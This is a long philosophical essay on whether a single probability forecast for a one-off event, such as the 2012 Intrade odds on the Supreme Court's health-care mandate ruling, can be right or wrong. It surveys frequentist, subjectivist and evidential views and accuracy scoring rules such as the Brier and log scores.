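# Whether a single probability for a one-off event can be right or wrong

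## What is being asked when a forecast is called right or wrong

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Weather services, insurers, intelligence analysts and betting markets produce such forecasts. Many of these forecasts concern something that will happen once or not at all, such as a court ruling or the death of a particular person within the year. Philosophers, statisticians and psychologists disagree about whether the outcome can show that the number was right or wrong.

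A case from June 2012 shows the difficulty. The United States Supreme Court was about to rule on the mandate to buy insurance in President Obama's health care law. Just before the ruling, prices on Intrade, a website where people bet on public events, implied a chance of about 70 percent that the Court would strike the mandate down. The Court upheld it. HuffPost's *Can we all agree now that there's not so much wisdom* (2012) called the conventional wisdom behind the price "dead wrong". David Leonhardt of the New York Times, in an analysis excerpted as *The Market — The Wisdom Of Crowds — Turned Out To Be Wrong*, gave the market's figure as nearer 75 percent and also judged it wrong.

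If the traders had said flatly that the Court would strike the mandate down, nobody would dispute that verdict. A yes-or-no prediction excludes one of two outcomes, so anyone can check it by seeing whether the excluded outcome happened. A forecast of a 30 percent chance that the mandate will stand excludes neither outcome, though it makes striking it down the more likely one. When a reader asked whether the failure of a 99 percent forecast would show that the speaker was wrong, the philosopher Allen Stairs (2016) pointed out that "very probably not" does not entail "not". The outcome can flatly contradict only a forecast of exactly 0 or 100 percent.

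A forecast without a number is even harder to judge. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts that before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, the American joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had roughly a 30 percent chance of success and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy allegedly thought they meant better odds than that. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reports in *Edge Master Class 2015* (2015) that when people are asked to translate "could" or "might" into a probability, their answers range from about 10 to about 85 percent. A number at least makes clear what the forecaster committed to, even if it doesn't settle how a critic should respond when the event happens.

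A *credence* is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, so a trader who gave the mandate three chances in ten had a credence of 0.3 in its survival. The *outcome* is what happened, coded 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The puzzle is that no outcome can equal 0.3.

The outcome itself needs a clear definition, which it sometimes lacks. Good Judgment's *one question two tariffs* describes a prediction market on the Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026 that bundled distinct legal questions into a single contract. The Court ruled against the administration and the market avoided a dispute, but a more finely divided ruling could have left traders disagreeing about what had happened, which they would have had to settle before judging whose probability was better.

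A forecaster's *track record* is their past forecasts and the outcomes. Tetlock contrasts Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist in Nebraska, with Thomas Friedman, the New York Times columnist. Flack put probabilities on hundreds of questions over four years of a forecasting tournament with neutral umpires. Friedman has warned readers for decades about things that could or might happen, without giving numbers, so it is virtually impossible to score him.

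### How unique a one-off event is

A *one-off event* is an event that will not be repeated under conditions alike enough to give it a frequency of its own. Whether an event counts as one-off therefore depends on how alike the conditions must be. Henry Kyburg (2013) argues in *Objective Probability* that every event is unique but also belongs to a kind. A particular coin toss happens at one time and place and will never recur, and someone who knew the coin's momentum and its height above the table could presumably predict how it would land. People still group it with other tosses because experience has taught them which differences they can ignore.

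Kyburg's other example is whether his friend Sam will be at home tonight. That depends on whether there is a good Western in town and whether Sam has a chemistry examination tomorrow. But anyone who has known Sam for years has some idea of how often he goes to the movies on a weeknight. This knowledge is rougher than knowledge about coins, so Kyburg lets a frequency be a range instead of a single figure. On that account, the coin toss and Sam's evening differ in how wide the range is, and probability applies to both.

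*Probabilities are single-case, or nothing*, a 2004 paper, starts from repeated events instead of one-off ones. Even with ten thousand tosses of a fair coin, the claim that between 48 and 52 percent will land heads concerns one event, which will either happen or not. The paper compares relying on this claim to relying on someone with one lottery ticket in a million not to win.

A forecaster must also choose which past cases to group a new one with. These cases are its *reference class*, and *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows how quickly the choices multiply. To estimate the chance that a woman named Alice will die within twelve months, an insurer might look at women of her age and blood pressure. It could also group her by weight, job or marital status, and each grouping will generally give a different figure. Matching on everything known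 about her leaves too few cases to estimate from. Similarly, a forecaster of the mandate ruling could have looked at all challenges to federal laws, or only at those in which the justices' questions had gone badly for the government. The ruling was more of a one-off than a coin toss because the available classes were small and nobody had established which differences between cases mattered.

Whether an event is one-off affects what its probability means. Philip Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes a survey that asked pedestrians in five cities to explain "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow". Some in Berlin and New York thought that three meteorologists in ten expected rain, and a young woman in Athens said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of them. The standard meteorological reading is that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain follows in three cases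 out of ten. For a court ruling, there is no such set of similar cases. A 30% chance of a particular ruling can still be read as what Dawid calls personal probability. The 30% then describes the odds at which a particular person, with particular information, would be willing to bet.

### Four verdicts that "right" can express

People who call a forecast right may mean that it is *true*, or matches a fact. A yes-or-no prediction can match the outcome, but a credence of 0.3 would have to match some other fact. Some philosophers hold that there is such a fact, the event's true chance, but the outcome would not reveal it. Roth and colleagues observe that a world in which every day has an even chance of rain would look exactly like one in which God had picked half the days at random, before time began, and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest.

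They may instead mean that the forecast was *close to the outcome*. The mandate survived, which counts as 1, so a credence of 0.6 in its survival was closer than a credence of 0.3. Scoring rules such as the Brier and log scores penalize a forecast more the further it is from the outcome.

Or they may mean that the forecaster is *calibrated*: events to which the forecaster gives a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. Calibration describes a track record, and Foster and Vohra (2011) note in *Calibration* that the intuitive definition is meaningless for a single forecast.

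Finally, they may mean that the forecast was *well supported by the evidence* the forecaster had. Two people with different evidence can then give different numbers and both be right. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Someone who knows only how often Karl fails other exams has good grounds for one probability that he will fail, and someone who knows only how often other students fail statistics has good grounds for another.

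These verdicts can conflict. If someone who knew nothing about the mandate case had flipped a coin and, based on the result, announced a 95 percent chance that the mandate would survive, the forecast would have been very close to the outcome but supported by no evidence. A forecaster who gives heads 50 percent on every toss of a fair coin will be calibrated in the long run but never close to the outcome of any toss. If the coin has a hidden bias, 50 percent is still the sensible credence for anyone with no hint of it, but a believer in true chances must call it false.

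A well-reasoned forecast can also fail to come true. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, and he did not. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"*, reports Tetlock's remark that even investigators with no sympathy for the agencies found the belief correct given the facts then available. According to Alexander, the agencies concluded that they should keep making the reasonable judgment but admit a large chance of error. So the evidence may have supported saying that Hussein "probably" had the weapons, but not the agencies' level of confidence. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, expect an agency to be blamed for "getting it wrong" more often than it is praised for rigorous analysis,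 because people tend to judge decisions by their outcomes.

The search for Osama bin Laden illustrates all four verdicts. In Tetlock's telling, Obama's advisers gave probabilities from about 35 to 95 percent that bin Laden was in the compound at Abbottabad, with a median of about 75. He was there. The adviser who said 95 percent came closest, but that does not show who had read the intelligence best. Without a track record for each adviser, nobody can tell whose 95 percent forecasts usually come true. And if any number was true before the raid, it was arguably 100 percent, since bin Laden was already in the compound. Obama later spoke of "a 55/45 situation". Dawid asks whether the turn of events justified that figure "in any sense", and the answer depends on which sense is meant.

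### The wrong side of maybe

The newspapers' verdict on Intrade belongs to none of the four. It comes from reading any forecast above 50 percent as a "yes" and any below 50 percent as a "no", then checking that answer against the outcome. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner call this the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy" in *Superforecasting*. In their example, as given in SuperSummary's study guide, a meteorologist who predicts a 70 percent chance of rain also predicts a 30 percent chance of no rain, so a dry day does not by itself make the forecast inaccurate.

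The economist Robin Hanson made the same reply on behalf of Intrade in *Leonhardt Blows It*, writing that a market price of 75 percent amounts to a loud announcement that the market "would be wrong 1/4 of the time". Some misses are to be expected even when the probabilities are sound. Stairs (2013) gives the example of twenty independent events, each with a correct probability of 95 percent. It would be reasonable to expect each one to happen, but the chance that at least one will not is over 64 percent.

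Scoring a forecast only by which side of 50 percent it falls on also ignores most of the information in it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60 percent and two forecasters, one who says 60 percent and one who says 100. Both have a 60 percent chance of being marked right, although the first has the exact probability and the second is far too confident. This kind of scoring can also make a forecast seem more impressive than it is. After the 2012 American presidential election, commentators hailed the statistician Nate Silver for calling all fifty states, but a passage from *Superforecasting* that Alexander quotes points out that repeating each state's 2008 result would have scored forty-eight.

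Intrade's critics had better arguments than the one in their headlines. HuffPost complained that traders had paid too little attention to clues in the oral arguments that Chief Justice John Roberts might uphold the mandate as a tax. This criticism concerns how traders used the evidence, and it would have been equally strong if the ruling had gone the other way. HuffPost also cited earlier misses, including Howard Dean's defeat in the primaries and the Michael Jackson trial. A list of misses cannot show that a market is badly calibrated, because even in a well-calibrated market, 75 percent favourites should lose about a quarter of the time. Hanson replied that studies had consistently found such markets well calibrated, which at least addressed the market's record as a whole.

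There are five main views on whether the 30 percent chance of surviving that Intrade gave the mandate can be called right or wrong. One is that it can't be called either, because it left both rulings possible. Another is that accuracy comes in degrees, so since the mandate survived, 30 percent was less accurate than 60 and more accurate than 10. Some hold that only a record of many forecasts can be judged, so we should ask about Intrade's prices in general. Others let a single outcome count against a forecast that gave it a very low probability. On this view, the ruling would count strongly against a forecast of one in a thousand but hardly against one of 30 percent. And some would judge the reasoning, by asking whether 30 percent was sensible given what the traders knew on the morning of the ruling.

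## The view that no outcome can make a probability right or wrong

People who say that Intrade's 30 percent was neither right nor wrong may mean either of two things. The mathematician Richard von Mises held that a probability has no meaning for a single case, so on his view the ruling could neither confirm nor refute it. Another mathematician, Bruno de Finetti, thought that the number does have a meaning, because it expresses how confident somebody is, but he argued that a degree of confidence can't be true or false.

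### Numbers without meaning

Richard von Mises defined probability in terms of what he called a collective, an indefinitely long sequence of similar observations. In *The Limits of Numerical Probability*, the economist Hoppe (2007) sets out two conditions for such a sequence. The frequency of the feature in question must approach a fixed limit, and it must approach the same limit in any part of the sequence selected by a fixed rule. Milestones along a road fail the second condition. If a large stone marks each mile and a small one each tenth of a mile, one stone in ten is large, but counting only every second stone, starting from a large one, makes it one in five. No gambler has a rule for selecting throws of a die that changes the frequency of a six in this way.

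On this view, a probability is the limit of a relative frequency in a sequence of events, so it belongs to the sequence and not to any member of it. Crovelli's *On the Possibility of Assigning Probabilities to Singular Cases* quotes Richard von Mises applying this to life insurance. A "probability of death" describes a class, such as all insured men of forty-one in a given country who do no dangerous work. For one man the phrase "has no meaning for us at all", even if we know his health in detail. An insurer who gives Alice a 1 percent chance of dying this year has therefore not made a bad estimate, because Alice has no individual probability of death to estimate.

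His brother Ludwig, an economist, reached a similar conclusion in *Human Action*. He distinguished class probability from case probability. In class probability, we know how a whole class behaves but nothing about the individual case except that it belongs to the class. In case probability, we know some of the factors that will decide a particular event but not others. A surgeon who says that thirty patients in a hundred die of an operation is talking about a class. Ludwig called the presidential election of 1944 "a class by itself" because whatever it shared with other elections was irrelevant to who would win. Someone who put Roosevelt's chances at 9 to 1 could not have meant that he would win nine such elections out of ten. Ludwig called such odds "a metaphorical expression". His position is milder than his brother's because it lets people call Roosevelt's victory probable and objects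 only to the number.

Ludwig supports the distinction with an example from football, in which the Blues have always beaten the Yellows. He argues that if we treated this record as knowledge about a class, we would be certain that the Blues will win tomorrow, and we aren't. But a forecaster who reasons from frequencies needn't treat the record as complete. Ten wins, for example, could be a small sample from a rivalry in which the Blues usually win.

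Crovelli offers boxing as a counterexample. Two fighters who have never met have no shared record, yet bookmakers set odds from their common opponents, injuries, ages and weights, and would go bankrupt if those odds were poor. Staying in business is weak evidence of accuracy, though, because bookmakers also build a margin into their odds. Wysocki and Block (2020), in *Crovelli on Probability*, defend Ludwig and treat the dispute over the "correct" definition of probability as verbal. If they are right, the brothers' view only concerns how to use the word "probability", and people may still have good reason to put numbers on single events.

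Scott Alexander gives such reasons in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a 2024 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a team of experts who study whether people can land on Mars by 2050 and report, without any formal model, that it is "very unlikely". Nobody would call that report meaningless. But reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 is also very unlikely, and the three are clearly not equally unlikely. The team needs more grades, and a percentage scale provides a hundred. The argument challenges Ludwig in particular, because he accepted verbal grades and would have to explain why numbers are any worse.

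Critics also complain that giving a number implies knowledge the forecaster lacks. Alexander answers with three cases in which the right figure is 50 percent: a fair coin, a coin you suspect is biased without knowing which way, and an unknown process whose two outcomes have been arbitrarily labeled heads and tails. You know a great deal about the fair coin and nothing about the process. The figure describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone can ask separately how much evidence supports it.

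Alexander's last argument is that these numbers are useful whatever they are called. In his example, Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, puts the chance of President Biden's impeachment at 17 percent. The team is well calibrated, and an oil trader who relied on its numbers would do better in the long run than one who picked numbers at random. If a critic still denies that 17 percent is the probability of impeachment, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and go on using it in the same way. A follower of Richard von Mises could reply that the 17 percent is the frequency with which events happen when the team gives them that number. But then almost any event on which practiced forecasters give a number also belongs to a class, and the ban on single-case probabilities would forbid very little.

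### Numbers that express an attitude

De Finetti also thought that limiting frequencies were the wrong thing to care about. In *On the Probability Concept* (1933), he supposes that infant mortality in a country keeps falling toward zero. The limiting frequency of deaths in the endless sequence of births is then zero, but an insurer can't ignore the infants who will die this year.

De Finetti measured probability by betting. Someone who would pay 30 lire for a ticket worth 100 lire if an event occurs, and would just as willingly sell the ticket at that price, gives the event a probability of 0.3. If a person prices such tickets on a team winning, drawing and losing at 40, 20 and 30 lire, a rival can buy all three for 90 lire and is sure to collect 100. If the prices are 50, 20 and 40, the rival can sell all three instead, taking in 110 lire and paying out 100. The person avoids a sure loss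 only if the prices add up to 100. De Finetti called this requirement coherence, and it leaves people free to choose very different probabilities.

In a 1931 essay, published in English as *Probabilism* (1989), de Finetti wrote that however someone evaluates the probability of an event, "no experience can prove him right, or wrong". He later shortened this to the slogan "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" in a 1974 preface that compares objective probability to phlogiston, fairies and witches (quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part I)*). According to *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"* (Costa, 2026), readers often mistake the slogan for a rejection of probability itself. De Finetti was denying only that the world contains probabilities in the way it contains masses and temperatures.

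The argument for de Finetti's conclusion has three steps:

1. An outcome can contradict only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent, so neither ruling could have contradicted a credence of 0.3 in the mandate's survival.
2. Neither ruling could have proved it, because each was equally compatible with 0.1, 0.6 and every other credence strictly between 0 and 1.
3. There is no further fact for the number to match, so it is neither true nor false.

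The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they establish little. An outcome can count against a forecast without contradicting it. People who measure forecasts by their distance from the outcome will say so, as will people who abandon a forecast when an event it made very improbable happens. The third step does not follow from the first two and needs a separate argument that nothing besides the outcome could make a probability true.

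De Finetti tried to defend this view by examining what might make a probability right or wrong. One candidate is the event's true chance. He quotes the observation that people can bet on a coin after it has landed, provided nobody has looked. The result is already settled by then, so the probability must come from what the bettors don't know.

De Finetti argues that a long track record cannot prove a probability right or wrong any more than a single outcome can. Suppose a person says that heads has a probability of 1/2, tosses the coin 1,000 times and gets about 500 heads. The tosses produced one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. If 1/2 is right for every toss, each of those sequences was equally probable, including the one with no heads. The law of large numbers adds only that a frequency far from 1/2 is extremely improbable, which is itself a statement about probability.

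### Whether a probability statement can be true

Philosophers who reject the third step can say that the missing fact is about evidence. *Belief about Probability* (Buchanan and Dogramaci 2024) describes a fair coin toss that decides whether a second coin will have two heads or two tails. Once the first coin has landed, the second is either certain to land heads or certain to land tails, and people may have any degree of confidence about which. Yet if all you know is how the second coin was chosen, there is clearly a probability of 1/2 that it will land heads. This is the *evidential probability* of heads, the degree to which the evidence supports the claim that the coin will land heads. On this view, it was true that the mandate had a 30 percent probability of surviving if everything the traders knew that morning supported its survival to exactly that degree.

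De Finetti had considered a similar proposal in 1931. He thought that anyone judging how far evidence supports a claim must decide which circumstances bear on it, and that this decision is already a judgment of probability. When he denied that eclipses cause wars, he meant only that an eclipse tomorrow would not make him expect a war. A superstitious person would expect one, and de Finetti found no purely logical or empirical reason to prefer his own state of mind. The two-coin example is a strong reply, because the answer of 1/2 hardly seems to depend on temperament. But the example doesn't show that the evidence fixed an exact probability for the mandate, and Buchanan and Dogramaci leave readers free to think that evidence sometimes fixes no precise probability.

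Buchanan and Dogramaci hold that people should assess every probability, including their own past ones, by the evidence they have when they make the assessment. Now that we know the mandate survived, our evidence gives its survival a probability of 1, so we should call the traders' 30 percent false, as we should 60 or 95 percent. On this theory, the outcome makes every forecast short of certainty wrong, however sensible it was at the time, so this kind of falsity can't help anyone tell good forecasters from bad ones.

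Buchanan and Dogramaci go further and say that a credence is a belief about probability. According to Titelbaum's *Precise Credences*, most theorists treat the number as part of the attitude, so a trader is 30 percent confident that the mandate will survive. On Buchanan and Dogramaci's account, the trader fully believes that the mandate has a 30 percent chance of surviving, so the credence can be true or false like any other belief. Their account also explains why nobody should be 75 percent confident of a claim and 75 percent confident of its negation, since the two beliefs would be inconsistent.

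In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Sarah Moss defends a related position. She also puts probability into the content of beliefs and thinks that credences can amount to knowledge, but she denies that credences are beliefs about objective chances or about what one's evidence makes likely. According to Buchanan and Dogramaci, Moss can say only that the belief "rain is likely" is true if and only if rain is likely. De Finetti could have accepted truth in that thin sense, because to call the belief true is then just to hold it oneself.

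Moss distinguishes credences from beliefs about evidence partly because people sometimes cannot tell what their evidence supports. Lennertz (2025) develops an example in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3. She knows that the digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and that multiplication would give the answer, but she hasn't done the calculation. It seems reasonable for her to be 50 percent confident that the package has arrived. But she also knows that her evidence settles the matter, so the evidential probability that it has arrived is either 0 or 100 percent. Her credence of 50 percent therefore can't be a belief that the evidential probability is 50 percent.

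Buchanan and Dogramaci discuss a meteorologist whose data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but who can't read the data correctly because of a drug. They reply that the drug is part of the total evidence, so 50 percent may still be the correct figure. This reply works less well for Amy, because the digit follows from what she knows, whatever else she learns about herself.

Lennertz answers instead that Amy *accepts* the figure of 50 percent without believing it, as an engineer might accept Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land. She uses the figure to decide whether to send a neighbor for the package. Lennertz leaves open whether accepting a probability counts as having a credence. If it does, a person can reasonably hold some credences without claiming they are true, which is close to what de Finetti said about all credences. If it doesn't, Amy has no credence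 of 0.5, although she bets and plans as if she had one.

### Contradicting, retracting and calling a number absurd

People often talk about probabilities as though they were matters of fact. They dispute each other's probabilities, take back their own, and call some absurd. Anyone who agrees with de Finetti has to explain why people talk this way.

Suppose one trader says that the mandate has a 30 percent chance and another answers, "No, it's 70." If each were reporting a state of mind, both reports could be accurate and they would have nothing to argue about. De Finetti's defenders can say that the traders are expressing their confidence instead of reporting it. Attitudes clash when one person could not sensibly hold both, as when one passenger wants the window open and another wants it shut. A third person could profit from the traders' disagreement by buying a 100-dollar ticket from the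 first for 30 dollars and selling one like it to the second for 70, keeping 40 dollars whatever the Court decided.

Giving the statements truth conditions does not by itself explain the traders' disagreement any better. If each trader's claim concerned only that trader's own evidence, both could again be right. Buchanan and Dogramaci rely on their rule about assessing claims by one's present evidence to avoid this. Moss imagines two demigods who have the same evidence and believe all the same propositions, yet seem to disagree because one is more confident of rain than the other. Buchanan and Dogramaci object that the example assumes its conclusion, because on their account the demigods differ over the proposition that rain is likely.

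Retraction is less of a problem for de Finetti. A trader who goes from 30 to 80 percent after a leak from the Court has changed an attitude in response to news, much as people stop being afraid when they learn that a dog is tied up, and need not call the earlier 30 percent a mistake. If the 30 percent came from misreading the transcript of the oral arguments, the trader probably would call it a mistake, but "mistake" could then refer to the misreading. Buchanan and Dogramaci must call the earlier number false in both cases, which seems too harsh on the trader who had not yet heard the leak.

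The hardest of the three facts to explain is that some probabilities seem absurd. De Finetti describes a numerologist who is 90 percent sure that 7 will come up in a lottery draw and 80 percent sure that 39 will. To be coherent, the numerologist must give at least 70 percent to both coming up, because the probability that at least one doesn't is at most 10 plus 20 percent. A numerologist who does this breaks no law of probability. De Finetti agrees that such a person is crazy, but not that the person is in error. He compares the case to someone who declares castor oil the most delicious drink in the world, or who draws a house in perfect perspective from a very unnatural point of view.

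The comparison with taste is unconvincing. Someone who loves castor oil may have a good reason to drink it, but the numerologist's reasons for expecting 7 have nothing to do with how the balls are drawn. De Finetti would answer that "nothing to do with" expresses another probability judgment, as with the eclipse. His defenders can make a better comparison with fear. Fear of a harmless spider is neither true nor false, but it is unreasonable, and people can be argued out of it.

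Defenders of this view then have to say what makes a credence unreasonable, and coherence isn't enough to make one reasonable. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whose position Costa sets beside de Finetti's, held that rational people with the same information should ideally give the same probabilities. A defender who adopts this standard can call the numerologist's 90 percent unreasonable without calling it false. The same defender would judge Intrade's 30 percent by what the traders knew before the ruling. So would someone who thinks the figure was a claim about that evidence and could have been true.

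## Accuracy as closeness to what happened

De Finetti denied that any experience could prove a probability right or wrong. Yet he and the statistician Leonard Savage devised a game that scores people's stated probabilities against the outcome, which the philosopher James Joyce describes in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998). A player receives a dollar and gives a number for each of several claims. Once it is known which claims are true, the player pays back part of the dollar. The further the numbers are from 1 for the true claims and from 0 for the false ones, the more the player pays. De Finetti and Savage wanted the game to reveal how confident people are. Joyce thought that a penalty of this kind could also measure how well a person's credences fit the facts.

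Joyce argues that a full belief is either right or wrong, and all ways of being wrong count the same, whereas a credence is better the closer it is to the truth. He relies on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's distinction between guesses and estimates. Someone who guesses that a baseball player will get two hits in the next ten at-bats is equally wrong whether the player gets three or ten, but someone who estimates two hits does better if the player gets three than if the player gets ten. An estimate can even be a number that could never be exactly right, such as 3.27 hits.

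Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The ideal credence in the mandate's survival was therefore 1, and a trader whose credence was 0.3 was off by 0.7. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who also defends this view, thinks of accuracy as nearness to the credences an omniscient person would have, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011). Both can agree with de Finetti that the ruling did not contradict a credence of 0.3 and still call that credence less accurate than one of 0.6.

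Nothing else affects the forecast's accuracy in this sense, including the trader's reasons and how close the Court came to ruling the other way.

### The Brier and log scores

An *inaccuracy score* is a penalty that grows with the distance between a credence and the outcome. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist George Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the square of that distance. A credence of *q* in an event scores (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. Intrade's 0.3 for the mandate's survival scored 0.7², or 0.49, and would have scored 0.3², or 0.09, if the Court had struck the mandate down.

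The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For a credence of 0.3, it is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, if the event happens and −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, if it doesn't. Again 0 is best, but the score has no upper limit.

| Credence in survival | Brier, mandate upheld | Brier, mandate struck down | Log, mandate upheld | Log, mandate struck down |
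|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance has a Brier score of 0.980, and one who gave it a 0.1% chance has a barely worse score of 0.998. Their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who gave the event no chance has an infinite log score, which later successes cannot offset.

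Neither score captures every kind of closeness. The philosopher Graham Oddie imagines two people who are sure that the flag of Suriname has either two or three stars, when in fact it has one. The first thinks two and three are equally likely, and the second is certain of two. Oddie thinks the second is nearer the truth, since two is nearer to one than three is. But the Brier score, summed over the three possible answers, is worse for the second person (2) than for the first (1.5). This problem matters for someone who forecasts a quantity, such as a vote share, by dividing it into ranges, but it doesn't arise for a single yes-or-no event, which has only one false answer.

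### Why not use the plain difference?

The plain difference, or absolute error, is simpler than the squared difference. The reason for squaring is that it changes which number a person would expect to score best before anyone knows the outcome.

Suppose a trader has a credence of *p* in the mandate's survival and is considering whether to report some number *q*. By her own lights, there is a probability *p* that she will receive the penalty for a survival and a probability 1 − *p* that she will receive the other one. Her expected Brier score is

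*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what she reports. The second is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. If her credence is 0.3, she expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.3, 0.25 from reporting 0.5 and 0.30 from reporting 0. A score is *strictly proper* if the penalty you expect is lowest only when you report your actual credence. Both this score and the log score are strictly proper.

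With absolute error, a forecaster who has credence *p* and reports *q* has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. For a credence of 0.3, this is 0.3 + 0.4*q*, so an honest report of 0.3 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of 0 has the lowest possible, 0.3. In general, reporting 0 minimizes the expected penalty for any credence below 0.5, and reporting 1 does so for any credence above it. If absolute error were the right measure of accuracy, a person with a credence of 0.3 would also have to regard certainty that the event won't happen as more accurate than her own opinion.

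The philosopher Sophie Horowitz (2026) thinks that a rational person who uses a sound measure of accuracy must expect their own credences to be more accurate than any specific alternative. In *Guesswork*, she explains why with an analogy from David Lewis. A consumer magazine recommends a rival magazine as better than itself, but the two recommend different toasters. A reader who follows the first magazine's advice then gets two incompatible recommendations, so the first magazine can't be trusted.

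Joyce gave a separate argument for strict propriety in 2009, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*. If someone learns only that the chance of an event is exactly 0.3, then 0.3 is her only rational credence. But if a measure made some other credence look at least as accurate, she could rationally switch to it, which contradicts that assumption. Alan Hájek objects that some claims, such as claims about the chances themselves, may not have chances for anyone to learn. His objection is weaker for ordinary forecasts of rain or court rulings.

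### Credences that lose whatever happens

Strictly proper scores can also reveal a fault before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a trader has a credence of 0.3 that the mandate will survive and 0.8 that it will not. These add up to 1.1, which breaks the laws of probability. Under the Brier score, which is strictly proper, credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would be more accurate whether or not the mandate survives.

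- If the mandate survives, the trader's total Brier score is 0.7² + 0.8² = 1.13, and the alternative scores 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125.
- If the Court strikes it down, the trader scores 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13, and the alternative scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.

The alternative *dominates* the trader's credences, meaning that it scores better whatever the Court does. On a graph with the credence in survival on one axis and the credence in failure on the other, the two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every pair of credences that adds up to 1 lies on the straight line between them. The trader's pair lies off that line, and (0.25, 0.75) is the nearest point on it. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving to the nearest point reduces the squared distance to both outcomes by the same amount, here 0.005.

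For any continuous and strictly proper score, every set of credences that breaks the laws of probability has an alternative that obeys them and scores better in every possible case. De Finetti had already shown that people with such credences can be led into a sure loss of money. Joyce objected that losing money is a practical failing and needn't reflect how well someone's beliefs represent the world. The accuracy argument avoids this objection because a guaranteed loss of accuracy is a failure to represent the world well. It also doesn't rely on expected scores, which would be of doubtful use to someone whose probabilities don't add up.

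But the argument doesn't rule out any single credence between 0 and 1. If a trader raises a credence of 0.3 in survival to 0.4, her score will improve if the mandate survives and worsen if it doesn't. Any other change would also improve her score in one case and worsen it in the other, so no alternative is better in both. The second half of the theorem establishes that the argument also can't rule out any combination of credences that obeys the laws of probability. De Finetti's numerologist, who is 90 percent sure of a 7 in the lottery, passes the test as long as the numerologist's credences together obey those laws.

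### Which score is correct

Every score that improves as a credence moves toward the outcome ranks forecasts of a single event in the same order, so the choice of score can't affect who was closer about the mandate. It can affect how forecasters rank on total scores across several events. Suppose two events both happen, and one forecaster gave each a 30 percent chance while another gave 95 percent to the first and 5 percent to the second. The second forecaster has the better (lower) total Brier score, 0.905 against 0.98, but the first has the better total log score, 2.41 against 3.05.

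Philosophers have tried to settle the matter by stating conditions that any measure of accuracy must meet. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew derived the Brier score from conditions that include measuring distance in a straight line. Critics ask why we shouldn't add up the separate differences instead, as when measuring a walk along city blocks. That method leads back to absolute error. Suppose a football team can win, draw or lose. Someone who gives each result a credence of one third has a total absolute error of 4/3 whichever happens. Someone who gives each result a credence of 0 has a total of only 1, and so counts as more accurate despite being certain that none of the three will occur. This is a good reason to reject absolute error if we already accept the laws of probability, but Joyce's argument was supposed to establish those laws.

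Joyce's own conditions had a similar weakness. One requires that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate than either. Joyce defended this by arguing that if a change in someone's credences doesn't improve their accuracy, making the same change again shouldn't improve it either. The philosopher Patrick Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, found this argument invalid. The reasoning shows only that the halfway set can't be more inaccurate than the other two. All three could still be equally inaccurate, as can happen with absolute error. Maher also rejects a second condition and argues that Joyce's proof fails without these two.

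Robert Williams and Pettigrew have a better way to exclude absolute error. They start from Frank Ramsey's remark that if a man always has the same degree of confidence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, that confidence should ideally match the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Suppose someone must give the same credence *q* to three claims, two of which are true. By Ramsey's standard, the best credence is 2/3. The total Brier score, 2(1 − *q*)² + *q*², is lowest at 2/3, but the total absolute error, 2 − *q*, is lowest at 1. Many strictly proper scores pass this test, so we can't use it to choose among them.

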